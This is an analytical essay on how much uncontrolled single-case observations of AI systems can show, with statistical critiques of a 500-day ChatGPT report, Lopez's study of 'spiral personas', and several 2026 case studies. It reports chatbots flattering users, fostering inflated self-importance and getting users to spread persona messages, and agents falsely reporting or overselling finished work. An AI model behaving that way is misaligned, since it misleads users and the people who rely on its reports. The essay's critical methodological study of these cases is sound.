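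Note-taking can filter the log a second time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions are remarkable, and the observer writes up 80% of those and 4% of the rest. The notes would then cover 40 remarkable sessions and 38 ordinary ones, and a reader would conclude that about half of the sessions were remarkable when the true share was 5%.

It is also easy to find patterns in a long record if the categories come afterwards. If an observer considers 20 kinds of unusual behaviour, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to be present by accident, the chance of "finding" at least one is

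1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

It is normal to begin by drawing categories from the record, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island agents, but an observer cannot use the same record to confirm those categories.

Finally, an observer may become attached to the system. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who mourned GPT-4o like a friend or lover when OpenAI retired it in August 2025. An attached observer can still copy a reply accurately, but will welcome some interpretations of it much more than others. Someone who has spent 18 months on a project has a similar reason to hope the project was special.

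### A 500-day exchange with ChatGPT

In November 2025, a retired audit manager from a Californian state agency submitted a report to LessWrong about more than 500 days of work with ChatGPT. He had used it to prepare his side of a probate dispute, which ended in a favourable settlement, and he estimated the exchange at two million words. He claimed that long, complex and emotionally important work had given the system "emergent" abilities that fresh instances lacked, though he did not claim that it was conscious.

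He printed several of his prompts, discussed alternative explanations and acknowledged that he had no control group. This makes the report easier to examine than most of its kind, and it shows that some of the prompts asked for the behaviour he was looking for. In one, he told the system that it had become his true partner and asked for proof that it was "more than a tool, a spark of emergent intelligence". It responded with a plan for organising his evidence, which it named the SPARK Protocol. He believed the system had invented the name itself, although his request contained the word "spark".

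He describes another prompt as deliberately open-ended but does not print it. The system replied that it could not prove it was anything beyond an AI program, so he had probably already suggested that it might be. He quotes the most important sentence of this reply in two wordings, so at least one must be inexact. His lettered exhibits run from C to M with gaps, which suggests he chose them from a larger set.

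The system was also less constant than his description, "a single ChatGPT-4 instance", implies. Two million words is roughly 2.7 million tokens, and a 128,000-token context window would hold about 5% of that. Older details had to come from saved memories, earlier chats or reminders in his own prompts. Lopez notes that in April 2025, during the 500 days, OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to remember past chats. She also notes an update in March, so OpenAI may have caused part of any change he saw.

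To test his claim, he compared the old system with fresh ones.

| Test | Difference he reported | What the comparison left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| News of the settlement | The old system recalled the case in detail and called him "brother"; fresh systems offered brief congratulations | The fresh systems did not have the case history, and they included other models, such as Claude and ChatGPT-5 |
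| Advice on stress before a hearing | The old system used his habits and routines; the ordinary answer was generic | The generic answer came without access to those facts |
| Plans for disputes in five new fields, such as research misconduct in radio astronomy | The old system gave detailed, multi-step plans | He summarises the ordinary answers without printing them, and all five problems involved legal or regulatory disputes |
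| An instruction to maximise the user's distress | Both systems refused, but the old one cited "Protective Coherence" and the fresh one "Non-Maleficence" | An earlier prompt had required the old system to define a value of its own |

The comparisons kept the request roughly the same but varied almost everything else that came with a long history. They support the claim that a system gives more personal answers when it has access to someone's past conversations, but this does not require a new ability. A fairer comparison would have given the saved text to a fresh instance of the same model. If its answers had been just as personal, the text alone would have explained the difference.

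He also knew which system had written each answer when he judged it, and he reports no repeated trials. In the distress test, which he considered perhaps his strongest single piece of evidence, both systems refused and differed only in the reasons they gave. He acknowledges in his list of limitations that a model's account of why it did something may not describe what happened inside it.

The observer attributed the supposed change to months of feedback, which he believed had worked like training. But conversations do not update ChatGPT's weights, so any effect of the 500 days had to come through saved or repeated text, which is why the missing comparison matters so much.

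### Seven verdicts that were not independent

The retired audit manager then showed his evidence to Copilot, Llama 4, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini. He questioned them separately and asked them for ordinary explanations. All seven called the behaviour emergent. He argued that competing companies have no reason to praise a rival's product, and that seven systems were extremely unlikely to make the same mistake.

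All seven systems were trained on human approval and learned from much of the same text. Training on approval is more relevant to how a chatbot answers one user's question than its company's commercial interests, which have little effect. Two of the supposed competitors were also closely related to the system under study, because ChatGPT-5 was OpenAI's own model and Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

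More importantly, the seven systems judged material that one person had selected and described. That material already contained words such as "emergent" and "spark", and Copilot ended its verdict by saying that this was not just a spark but a flame. The systems' use of similar language was therefore weak evidence that they had found the same thing independently.

Even seven independent verdicts would have added little if the judges were too generous. Suppose that each model says "emergent" 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. These figures are invented, but they show how to weigh such a verdict. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If the claim started with a probability of 1%, its odds were 1 to 99, and seven independent verdicts raise them to

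(1/99) × 1.125⁷ = 0.023

This corresponds to a probability of about 2.3%. Reaching even odds would take about 39 independent verdicts of the same quality. If the seven systems all repeated one shared judgement, they would count as a single verdict, and the probability would rise to only about 1.1%.

By the same figures, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven independent models would all answer "emergent" 48% of the time if the claim were true and 21% of the time if it were false. A single judge that answered "emergent" for 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones would raise the probability from 1% to 8.3%, more than a unanimous verdict from the seven generous judges would.

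An observer who wants to rely on AI judges could measure how often they approve false claims by giving them transcripts from a fresh instance, described as enthusiastically as the real case, and counting how many the judges call emergent. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* predicts that the number would be high. In its author's experience, models praise any idea that is more coherent than about 3 out of 10. Asking for a brutally honest opinion does not solve the problem, because a judge that condemns everything is just as uninformative.

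*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, another essay for people in this position, recommends asking for an assessment from a fresh account, or at least with memory and personalisation turned off, which removes some of the personal cues. It also recommends deciding how much weight the answer deserves before reading it, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome verdict or exaggerate a welcome one. Even with these precautions, the model could be about equally likely to give the same verdict whether or not the breakthrough is real, which would make the verdict weak evidence.

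Like the 500-day report, another report that LessWrong rejected uses AI systems as witnesses. In it, Camerlinck describes five weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that produced a stable pattern of behaviour called "Nyx". The three evaluators were Google's AI tools, Claude and the system that had produced the behaviour. After an accidental memory wipe, the system described an imaginary body for Nyx much as it had before, and Camerlinck concluded that the pattern did not depend only on stored memory. But the same model may give similar descriptions to many users, and Camerlinck had partly rebuilt the system from saved material. Asking 20 fresh instances for a description would have shown how surprising the match was.

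### Thousands of accounts and one reader

Lopez avoided one weakness of these reports by studying other people's conversations. To learn what chatbots were doing in cases that the press had called AI-induced psychosis, she looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She did this by hand, in case an AI system tampered with the results.

She found a recurring pattern she calls the "spiral persona". A chatbot takes on a character that claims to be self-aware, writes at length about spirals and recursion, and gets its user to promote its messages. In a typical case, someone announced in April 2025 that they had "awakened" ChatGPT and soon began posting manifestos on its behalf. Some users then spread "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats, and others saved "spores", files for restoring one particular persona. Some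 set up online communities or campaigned for AI rights. By the summer, AI-written text had almost entirely replaced some users' own posts.

Lopez stresses that most of these people were not psychotic and that the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She also says the phases varied in timing and that she arranged some by month to make the story easier to follow.

The dates are among Lopez's best evidence. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the beginning of April, nearly always involving GPT-4o. She suspects an update of 27 March, because the unusually agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon reversed came in late April, too late to explain the increase. ChatGPT's new memory, introduced on 10 April, also seems to have come too late, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand. Other readers can check this argument because the posts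 are dated.

She also tried some of the seed prompts, and about half produced a persona of the right kind, even on ChatGPT 5. The experiment was small and informal, but it matters for claims that such personas emerge over time, because if a single prompt can produce the persona, months of shared history are not necessary.

Other conclusions depend much more on Lopez's judgement. She lists heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of heavy ChatGPT users without a persona. She could see only people who posted publicly, so the study does not show how common such cases are. Two thousand cases would be about one in 95,000 of ChatGPT's daily users, which she estimated at 190 million, but nobody knows how many more people kept similar conversations private.

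Lopez also asked several models to translate a persona's message written in emojis and other symbols, and found that their translations overlapped. She concluded that the symbols carried some meaning, though not very precisely. The translations could also have overlapped because the models interpret emojis in similar ways, much as the seven AI judges shared a tendency to approve.

Readers objected most strongly to the parasite analogy. One critic argued that Lopez examined the texts closely but neglected what the users believed. People who think a conscious being needs their help have an obvious reason to post its messages, so their behaviour may be misguided altruism. The critic compared her approach to describing Christianity as an unusual text that infects people without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

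Another reader defended the approach by arguing that a message can spread well whether or not it is true. The critic answered that nobody can predict which messages will spread without knowing why people choose to pass them on, and that those reasons are psychological.

Lopez replied that she had reserved the word "parasite" for cases with tangible harm. She had avoided discussing individual delusions because she did not want to expose or psychoanalyse strangers. She had tried to write that most cases were harmless, but could not honestly do so. She thought the chatbots had encouraged an inflated sense of importance in many users, and that a user's good motives did not make a relationship less parasitic.

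Lopez and the critic disagree about how to explain the pattern, but their exchange casts little doubt on the pattern itself. The posts alone are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Her study covers many more people than the 500-day report, but one person decided which accounts belonged together and what their common features meant. A second reader might have grouped the accounts differently.

### LessWrong's rule against case studies

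LessWrong rejected the 500-day report under its rule "No Basic LLM Case Studies". The moderators said that such reports are almost always very similar, that their writers usually overestimate how new or interesting the case is, and that most seem to be examples of "Parasitic AI", the phenomenon named in Lopez's title.

They also have a practical reason for caution. Posts about conversations with a model take little effort to produce, so a site that welcomes them can expect many poor ones. In the discussion *LW is probably not the place for “I asked this LLM (x) and here’s what it said!”*, a moderator conceded that such posts can be interesting, and gave the example of GPT-4 writing a quine, a program that prints its own code.

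A blanket rule also discards true reports. If 5 of every 1,000 submissions describe something real and new, rejecting them all loses those 5. If a reviewer needs an hour for each submission and recognises 4 of the 5, each discovery takes 250 hours. A forum with a few moderators can reasonably decide that it doesn't have the time, while a research institute or an AI developer might decide that it does. The word "basic" also seems to allow reports with better evidence than one person's transcripts.

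LessWrong keeps rejected posts public, which limits the harm from mistaken rejections. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced this policy, describes the moderators' judgement as fallible and invites readers to look for good posts that were wrongly rejected. The 500-day report can be examined because of this policy.

The moderators apply the rule to a whole type of submission, so a rejection under it is not evidence that a particular report is false. The reference to parasitic AI also has limited weight, because Lopez developed that category from her own reading, and a moderator who places a new report in it has not tested whether it fits. The reasoning could become circular if people later cite such rejections as further cases of parasitic AI.

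### When the observer is also the subject

In the most extreme form of lone observation, the researcher designs the system, uses it and records its effects on themselves. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes such a case. In early February 2026, Cheng spent about three days writing a set of instructions for a commercial chatbot, finishing after a night without sleep. The instructions defined an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a "meta" mode for examining the system itself. They also included a file about Cheng's values, attachments and self-image, which the chatbot was supposed to use only in the emotional mode.

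On the morning the system was finished, Cheng wrote to a friend that it could think and reflect on Cheng's behalf. The next day, Cheng asked an acquaintance for criticism that did not come from an AI. Cheng then wrote a new style file for the system, had it write a reply to the criticism, and sent the reply without saying that the system had written it. The acquaintance noticed something robotic about it. During a screen-sharing session the same day, a second person saw that Cheng had stopped answering and was typing the conversation into the chatbot instead, and at first thought this was a demonstration.

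On 7 February, after sleeping with the help of prescription medication, Cheng disclosed what had happened. Cheng returned to the system the next day, for reasons the paper calls unknown. A redesigned system required the user to delete the conversation before changing modes, and Cheng and Song report no similar problems with it.

They explain the failure partly by how language models process context. A model gives each token a score s for its relevance to the next step, and converts the scores into attention weights:

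weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential in the attention formula is never zero, so an instruction to ignore the personal file can reduce the file's influence but cannot guarantee that none remains. Deleting the file from the context does guarantee this. The argument is sound, but a positive weight can be negligible. A token whose score is 10 points below another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. Cheng and Song accept that models often follow such instructions, and the formula cannot show how much the file affected these conversations.

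They grade their claims by strength, which few reports of this kind do. They rate the argument about attention as the most robust because it does not depend on Cheng's state of mind. They give the behavioural account a medium grade because Cheng has been diagnosed with bipolar I disorder, and they cannot rule out that the cause was a hypomanic episode, a period of unusually high energy and impulsive behaviour. They give the 48-hour timescale the lowest grade and do not claim that it applies to other people.

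Several facts count against the medical explanation, including five years without a recorded recurrence and the rapid change when someone interrupted the sessions. The comparison between the two systems is weaker evidence because Cheng used the redesigned version only after sleep, medication and several days of thinking about what had gone wrong, any of which might have prevented a second episode.

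The paper's main advantage over the 500-day report is its two outside witnesses. Messages from the time record their reactions, and neither witness knew about the theory the paper later proposed. They are not completely independent, since one became a co-author after the events and both confirmed descriptions extracted from the logs for the paper. Still, they noticed a change in Cheng's behaviour that Cheng was not acting on.

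Cheng was also well placed to recognise the problem, having studied mathematics and built a working copy of GPT-2, an early language model. On 6 February, Cheng wrote that most changes AI causes in people's thinking are irreversible, and described deliberately choosing a rapid version of that process. The paper presents this message as accurate, and argues that Cheng's self-awareness had begun to serve the system instead of providing a way out. But Cheng started to recover the next morning, so the message was wrong at least about irreversibility.

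## What can one uncontrolled case establish?

A single case can show that a behaviour can occur, refute a rule that allows no exceptions, or suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Even with a careful observer and a complete log, a single case gives little information about how common the behaviour is in other systems, and it seldom identifies the cause.

### Five kinds of claim

The table uses the example of an agent that reports finishing work it did not do.

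| Claim | Example | Can one uncontrolled case support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | This agent made a false report on 9 May | Yes, if the log is genuine and complete |
| A general rule is false | "Agents with this safeguard never make false reports" | Yes, if the rule allows no exceptions |
| A hypothesis deserves testing | Agents make more false reports after criticism | Yes, but the same case cannot also confirm it |
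| A behaviour occurs at a certain rate | Such agents make false reports in 10% of sessions | Only for this system in this period |
| Something causes the behaviour | Saved notes make reports less accurate | Rarely, because this usually needs a comparison |

The 500-day exchange with ChatGPT supports the existence claim that the system wrote striking replies. Calling those replies emergent is a claim about their cause, which needs a comparison with a fresh instance, and that comparison is missing.

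Many rules about AI systems allow exceptions, and one case is much weaker evidence against those. Suppose a developer claims that false reports occur in at most one session in 1,000, and an observer finds one false report in 100 sessions. Even if the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, an observer would find at least one 9.5% of the time. An observer would find two or more only about 0.5% of the time, so that result would be much stronger evidence against the developer's claim. Both figures assume that the observer chose the 100 sessions before knowing what was in them.

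The way observations are gathered in a case can also hide evidence against a hypothesis. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes one physicist supervising an agent that wrote scientific software, and reports no occasion when the physicist's intuition was wrong. It attributes this to selection bias, because the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck. Nobody compared the physicist's intuition with the agent's decisions when the agent was doing well.

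Observing one agent for longer gives a better estimate of that agent's rate but hardly improves the estimate for agents in general. If b is the standard deviation of the true rate between agents, k the number of agents and n the total number of sessions, then

standard error = √(b²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

If the average rate across agents is 20% and the standard deviation between agents is, for illustration, 10 percentage points, observing one agent for 1,800 sessions estimates the average with a standard error of 10.0 points. Observing twenty agents for 90 sessions each takes the same total number of sessions and reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. These calculations assume that each agent's sessions are independent, which understates both standard errors.

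*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) uses a suitable design from epidemiology, the cohort study, which follows a group and compares members who differ in some respect. It reports odds ratios adjusted for other differences and examines how much agents built on the same language model vary. The agents worked in standardised virtual environments, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

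Collecting many single cases doesn't produce a rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gathers publicly disclosed failures of AI agents and warns that its counts do not estimate how often such failures happen. One research site supplied the largest share of reports, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The registry also has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

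A before-and-after comparison by one person can show that an improvement is unlikely to be due to chance without showing what caused it. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a method for giving AI tools fuller background information. With the method, 110 of 200 answers were acceptable at the first attempt, compared with 16 of 50 without it. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But one operator produced all the data without a controlled comparison, so practice, easier tasks or better models might account for some of the improvement.

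### The defence of single cases

Social scientists have argued about single cases for decades, and writers on AI now borrow their terms. The most important is "analytic generalisation", which comes from Robert Yin, who wrote a standard textbook on case studies. According to BetterEvaluation's summary of Yin's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Case Study Research*, researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur.

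Yin compares a case study to an experiment. Both are meant to develop a theory, and neither is a sample from a population. But he notes, in a passage BetterEvaluation quotes, that scientific facts rarely rest on a single experiment. He recommends stating the theory at the start, basing it on earlier research, collecting evidence on rival explanations and, if possible, studying more than one case.

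In 2004, the political scientist John Gerring defined a case study as an intensive study of one unit, done to understand a larger class of similar units. He considered case studies better suited to exploring a question than to confirming an answer, and better at showing how a cause works than how large its effect is.

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg argued that one black swan refutes the rule that all swans are white, and that a well-chosen case can support a general claim. For example, a researcher might study the agent with the strongest safeguards against false reports. If even that agent makes them, agents with weaker safeguards probably do too.

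The standard reply is that a single case leaves many possible explanations, which an experimenter could narrow by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. Flyvbjerg's argument also requires researchers to choose the case before they know the result. People usually write about an AI system because it has already done something remarkable, so a case chosen this way provides little evidence about other systems.

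In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing with Julian Stanley, dismissed uncontrolled single cases as having almost no scientific value. By 1975 Campbell had softened this view, arguing that a good theory yields many predictions about a single case, so an observer can reject the theory when enough of them fail. This works only if the observer states the predictions precisely and reports the ones that fail.

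### Do studies of AI systems meet these standards?

Yin calls a case "revelatory" when it lets researchers study something they could not study before. Cheng and Song use a similar idea in their account of Cheng's dependence on a chatbot. They write that a single-subject study is appropriate when the phenomenon is rare, the researcher has privileged access and the aim is to generalise to theory. They say their case meets all three conditions.

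They have a good claim to privileged access, since they could use private messages from the time and knew what Cheng had intended. They give less reason to think the phenomenon is rare. They say their theoretical framework came before the events, and they discuss a rival explanation, Cheng's bipolar disorder, at length. This satisfies two of Yin's recommendations, although a dated document setting out the theory's predictions would be better evidence than a later statement. They acknowledge that their ethical argument needs independent cases.

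In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) use the idea of analytic generalisation more carefully. One of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks using coding agents to build a system that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. The team used 88 field notes to develop a theory of "governance conversion", in which engineers turn recurring agent failures into lasting rules and checks.

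The team could compare the professor's notes with the project's 18,662 recorded code changes. A second author also re-coded ten incidents without seeing the professor's labels. The two agreed on the class of all ten and on the most detailed label for five of seven. Five of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and the second author used categories the professor had developed.

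Davis and colleagues derived the theory from this project, so the project can't test it. They recognise this, calling the theory a candidate and offering predictions for other researchers to test. They have made the conceptual claim that Yin asks for, but have not yet shown that the theory applies elsewhere.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) also make a prediction that others can test. Over ten weeks, their agent ran roughly 100 experiments to improve an image-recognition model. It made rapid gains, stalled for dozens of experiments and then recovered. They predict the same sequence on comparable problems.

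The researchers' claims about cause go further than their evidence. In the abstract, they state that giving the agent more ways to act triggered the recovery. But when they gave it access to scientific literature, they also told it to base its ideas on that literature and allowed it to change the code more freely. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that several things changed at once and say only that the recovery coincided with literature access.

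They also argue that their workflow was the main reason the agent preferred small, safe ideas. The workflow kept a change only if it improved the result immediately, so the search could advance only through such improvements, whoever proposed the ideas. But the agent might not have proposed bolder ideas under a different rule. Testing this would require a second run.

### Jane Goodall at Gombe

Advocates of observing AI systems often cite Jane Goodall, who began watching wild chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania, in July 1960. That autumn she saw a chimpanzee she had named David Greybeard push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the insects that clung to them. She also saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs to make better probes. Many anthropologists then believed that only humans made tools, and observing a few animals at one site was enough to refute that belief.

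Observers at other sites confirmed that chimpanzees use tools, but the tools differed. Some West African chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, but chimpanzees at Gombe do not. In 1999, Andrew Whiten and colleagues compared seven long-term studies and listed 39 behaviours that were common in some communities and absent in others. Anyone who had generalised from Gombe to all chimpanzees would have been wrong about many of these behaviours.

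Goodall's reports of aggression were harder to interpret. In the 1960s her team gave the chimpanzees bananas to keep them near the camp, and fights broke out around the food. Between 1974 and 1978, males from one community killed several males from a neighbouring group that had split off from it. Critics, including Margaret Power in a 1991 book, argued that the feeding had made the animals unnaturally violent.

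The killings at Gombe certainly happened, and the dispute was about their cause. More observation at Gombe could not settle it, because the feeding had affected the chimpanzees under study and there was no comparable unfed group there. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compared 18 chimpanzee communities and found that differences in human disturbance, including feeding, did not explain the differences in killing. Some anthropologists still disagree, but the comparison provided evidence that could not have come from Gombe alone.

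### An AI system can be rerun

Goodall could not repeat her 1960s observations of chimpanzees without the bananas she fed them, but someone studying an AI system can often test a suspected cause in an afternoon by running fresh instances with and without it. The instructions Cheng wrote took up about 23 kilobytes, small enough to load into 20 fresh instances.

Controlled tests of an AI system are not always possible. A developer may retire the model or hide part of what its product remembers, and nobody can reset the person in the conversation. But an observer can save a copy of the notes and instructions on the first day, even without knowing what will need testing later. Goodall could not have used controls for much of what she wanted to know, but a researcher who studies an AI system without them should explain why.

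### FIREMAY: seventeen months of conversation

*Relational Structure in Motion* (Kihara, 2026) examines FIREMAY, a project in which one person, Kihara, talked with several chatbot characters. The study's archive runs mainly from March 2025 to August 2026. Kihara calls the characters "response positions", meaning recognisable ways of answering that developed in conversation, and does not claim that they are conscious.

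The main example began on 3 April 2025, when a reply described a silent, unnamed "structure" in the background. Kihara greeted it and, later that day, mentioned it in another conversation as "Structure-san". On 6 June a reply didn't seem to fit any of the existing characters. Kihara asked who it was, identified it as Structure-san, and asked whether it had also caused earlier events. The chatbot said yes and gave a longer history. Eight days later, it continued its story even after Kihara corrected the dates. In July 2026 it reread the early logs and declined to claim that it had caused those events.

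Kihara is unusually open about what the case can't show. The paper does not claim to estimate how common such characters are, identify a cause, or offer a procedure that would reproduce them. Kihara cannot separate the effects of the shared history from those of model updates and memory features. The paper also includes episodes that don't fit a simple account, and Kihara weakened some earlier claims after rereading the archive. Most of the archive remains private, so readers must rely on Kihara's selection from it.

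The remaining claim is that an account of fixed characters cannot adequately describe FIREMAY, because the characters changed over time. This is probably true, but almost any long conversation would support it. Kihara writes that finding the pattern elsewhere in a weaker or different form, or not at all, would be informative, but does not say which of these results would count against the paper's account. By Gerring's definition, the paper also needs to state more clearly which larger class FIREMAY belongs to.

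A narrower existence claim would be more useful to other researchers. On 6 June, the chatbot accepted a past its user had suggested and then added to it. Researchers could suggest an invented past to 50 fresh instances, ask another 50 a neutral question, and count how many in each group claim a past.

Another possible explanation is that an update affecting many users contributed to both FIREMAY's silent structure and the sudden rise in self-aware chatbot characters that Lopez found on Reddit. The structure appeared in the same week as the rise, and Kihara's main examples also come from ChatGPT. Fresh instances of the version Kihara used might have helped to test this, if OpenAI still offered it.

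### An agent in a researcher's work for 115 days

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a system of agents that Alzahrani, a physician and researcher, used from 31 January to 25 May 2026. The system had memory files, scheduled tasks and access to software tools. It was active on at least 96 of the 115 days and left 75,671 distinct records. Its memory contained 482 entries that Alzahrani counted as completed work and 889 that recorded failures, corrections, checks or safety rules.

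Alzahrani acknowledges being the study's user, designer, data source, analyst and beneficiary. The study had no baseline period or control group, and nobody else coded the 889 entries. It also did not systematically count abandoned or failed work, so the 482 completed items do not establish a success rate. That rate would be much higher if the system had abandoned 50 tasks than if it had abandoned 2,000.

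The record is good evidence that one researcher could keep such a system running for months and use it for many kinds of work. But Alzahrani describes the principal finding as an expansion in the capacity and scope of academic work. Calling it an expansion implies a comparison between the 115 days and what would have happened without the system, which the study didn't measure. The finding closely resembles a causal claim about productivity, which the paper's limitations section rules out.

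The paper's figures on memory have a similar problem. In May, 82.9% of the recorded tokens were cache reads, meaning text that the provider had already processed and could reuse. Alzahrani suggests that the work increasingly depended on accumulated context, but the detailed token records cover only 25 days of that month, and a single share for that period cannot show an increase. Agents also resend much of the same text at every step, so a long session with an empty memory could produce a high share too.

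A direct test may have been possible, because Alzahrani made a backup of the system during the study. With a working copy, someone could give the system the same 30 tasks with and without its memory files, and a reviewer could judge the results without knowing which version produced them. This would show what the memory contributed, though not how productive Alzahrani would have been without an agent.

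### M-CARE and the medical case report

Doctors have long used case reports to describe unusual patients, and in 2013 a group of researchers published a checklist for them called CARE. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, adapts the format to AI systems. Each report has 13 sections:

- the model, its instructions and how the observer reached it
- the problem that prompted the report
- a summary of events in order
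- how the observer obtained the data, and how strong the evidence is
- earlier cases involving the same model
- the findings
- a proposed diagnosis
- alternative explanations
- a rating of the model, its instructions, the fit between them and the surrounding context
- possible remedies
- the model's own account
- the expected course of the problem
- plans for follow-up

The format's main benefit is exposing gaps, because an observer who has never considered another explanation has to leave that section empty. Jeong also grades the evidence from Level 1, for anecdotes and self-reports, to Level 4, for controlled experiments that another group has replicated. Of the 20 cases in the collection, 8 are at Level 1, 11 at Level 2, 1 at Level 3 and none at Level 4.

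All eight Level 1 cases come from Hazel_OC, an agent on Moltbook that described its own behaviour over about 30 days. Jeong acknowledges that the usual doubts about who directs Moltbook agents apply, and that several of the supposed conditions might be parts of one behavioural profile. Two of the cases share a measurement, a half-life of 4.7 turns for the accuracy of the agent's confidence, so the eight cases are not independent observations.

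In one case, Hazel_OC reported that it received 312 instructions, 76 of them ambiguous, and never asked for clarification. It interpreted 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly. After someone added a rule about asking questions, it reported no rework during a ten-day trial. Jeong suggests the condition is easy to treat.

That is a causal claim based on very few events. The agent got about 35 of the ambiguous instructions wrong, and 21% of those mistakes led to rework, or about seven incidents in 30 days. At that rate, a ten-day period would average two to three incidents and have none about 9% of the time. The new rule may have worked, but an agent without it could also have gone ten days with no rework.

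Jeong cites AIDS, which doctors first recognised through reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men. A few cases were informative because doctors knew such infections were extremely rare in that group. An observer of an AI system rarely has a comparable baseline. A report that one agent never asks for clarification gives no reason to think the agent is unusual unless someone has counted how often fresh instances fail to ask.

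The Level 3 case is an experiment, but it tests a different behaviour. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played repeated rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and the other to defend itself carefully, cooperation fell to about 20%. Each condition had ten matches and only the instructions changed, so the experiment supports the claim that the instructions caused the drop in this game.

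Jeong then tried other games and gave each an index for how strongly the instructions affected play. Poker's index, which combined several measures, was 0.65. For the other four games, readers can easily calculate the raw change from the published figures.

| Game and measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Raw change | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: cooperation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
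| Avalon: timing of first sabotage | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Codenames: clues covering three or more words | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Chess: draws | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The raw changes for Avalon, Codenames and chess are almost identical, so the differences in their index values come from Jeong's rescaling. Jeong warns against comparing the sizes of the values but considers the ranking robust. These figures are much better evidence of a large effect in the trust game than of a steady decline across the five games.

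None of the games tested whether an agent fails to ask questions, promises work it doesn't do, or becomes overconfident in long conversations. Jeong argues that published research on sycophancy partly confirms the Hazel_OC cases, because sycophancy and the behavior in those cases may both come from training on human approval. That makes the proposed mechanism more plausible, but it does not check the agent's figures. Jeong calls for observations of other agents, which would be a more direct test.

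### From anecdote to experiment

Some informal observations have led to better measurements. The file-review benchmark, for example, confirmed Greenblatt's report that agents oversell their work, although Smyth and colleagues had to narrow his complaint to one kind of false claim they could count.

Another example is Infinite Backrooms, a website where Andy Ayrey published logs of unsupervised conversations between copies of Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Many of the conversations drifted towards mysticism, but his prompt had encouraged the models to explore their curiosity. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported on 200 conversations between copies of that model, each 30 turns long and with short, open-ended prompts. Every conversation included the word "consciousness", on average about 96 times. The repeated runs showed that the tendency was common in the newer model under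 those conditions, but did not identify its cause.

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had started leaving tasks unfinished. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch reported that GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers about 5% shorter when told that the month was December instead of May. The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce this result but found no statistically significant difference.

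Arawjo's result removed most of the reason to believe the seasonal explanation but did not rule it out, because a small study could easily miss a 5% difference. The original complaint had better support, since in January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was intended to reduce cases of "laziness".

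## How can other researchers check an observation?

Ian Arawjo could test the claim that GPT-4 is lazier in December because the experiment needed little more than a prompt with a date in it. A record of several months of observation is harder to check. Other researchers can read the same transcripts and label them again, which is called re-coding. They can also re-run the procedure on the same model snapshot, or look for the behaviour elsewhere with new observers and other systems. All three count as replication, but a failure means something different in each case.

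### Re-coding, re-running and looking elsewhere

| | Re-coding | Re-running | Looking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The transcripts | The snapshot, instructions, tools and starting memory | The definition of the behaviour |
| What a failure suggests | The category is vague, or the first coder read too much into the text | The behaviour arose by chance, or depended on something nobody recorded | The behaviour belongs to one system, one group of users or one observer |
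| What survives a failure | The events in the log | The fact that it happened once, if the log is genuine | The finding about the original system |

Re-coding takes the least work of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor did something similar when they objected to the GPT-4 programming test, since they accepted the model's answers and disputed only how to score them. A successful re-coding shows that two people read the record the same way, but not whether the behaviour would happen again.

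Other researchers can check an observation by re-running the experiment, but only if they run it enough times. If a behaviour appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that five re-runs would all miss it. Researchers also need the original starting conditions. Akkil and colleagues released the prompts, logs and configurations of their simulated towns, but anyone who wants identical conditions has to switch off the live weather and news. Nobody could re-run the AI Village's first fundraiser, because it depended on its 2025 audience.

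The best way to test a general claim is to look for the same behavior in other settings, but this is a poor way to check the original report. Chimpanzees at Gombe don't crack nuts, but that casts no doubt on the observers who saw chimpanzees do so in West Africa. If researchers don't find the behavior, the result is easier to interpret when they have changed the observer, the model and the users one at a time.

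### Six safeguards

An observer can make all of these checks easier by taking precautions during the study. Each precaution prevents one particular error but still allows another.

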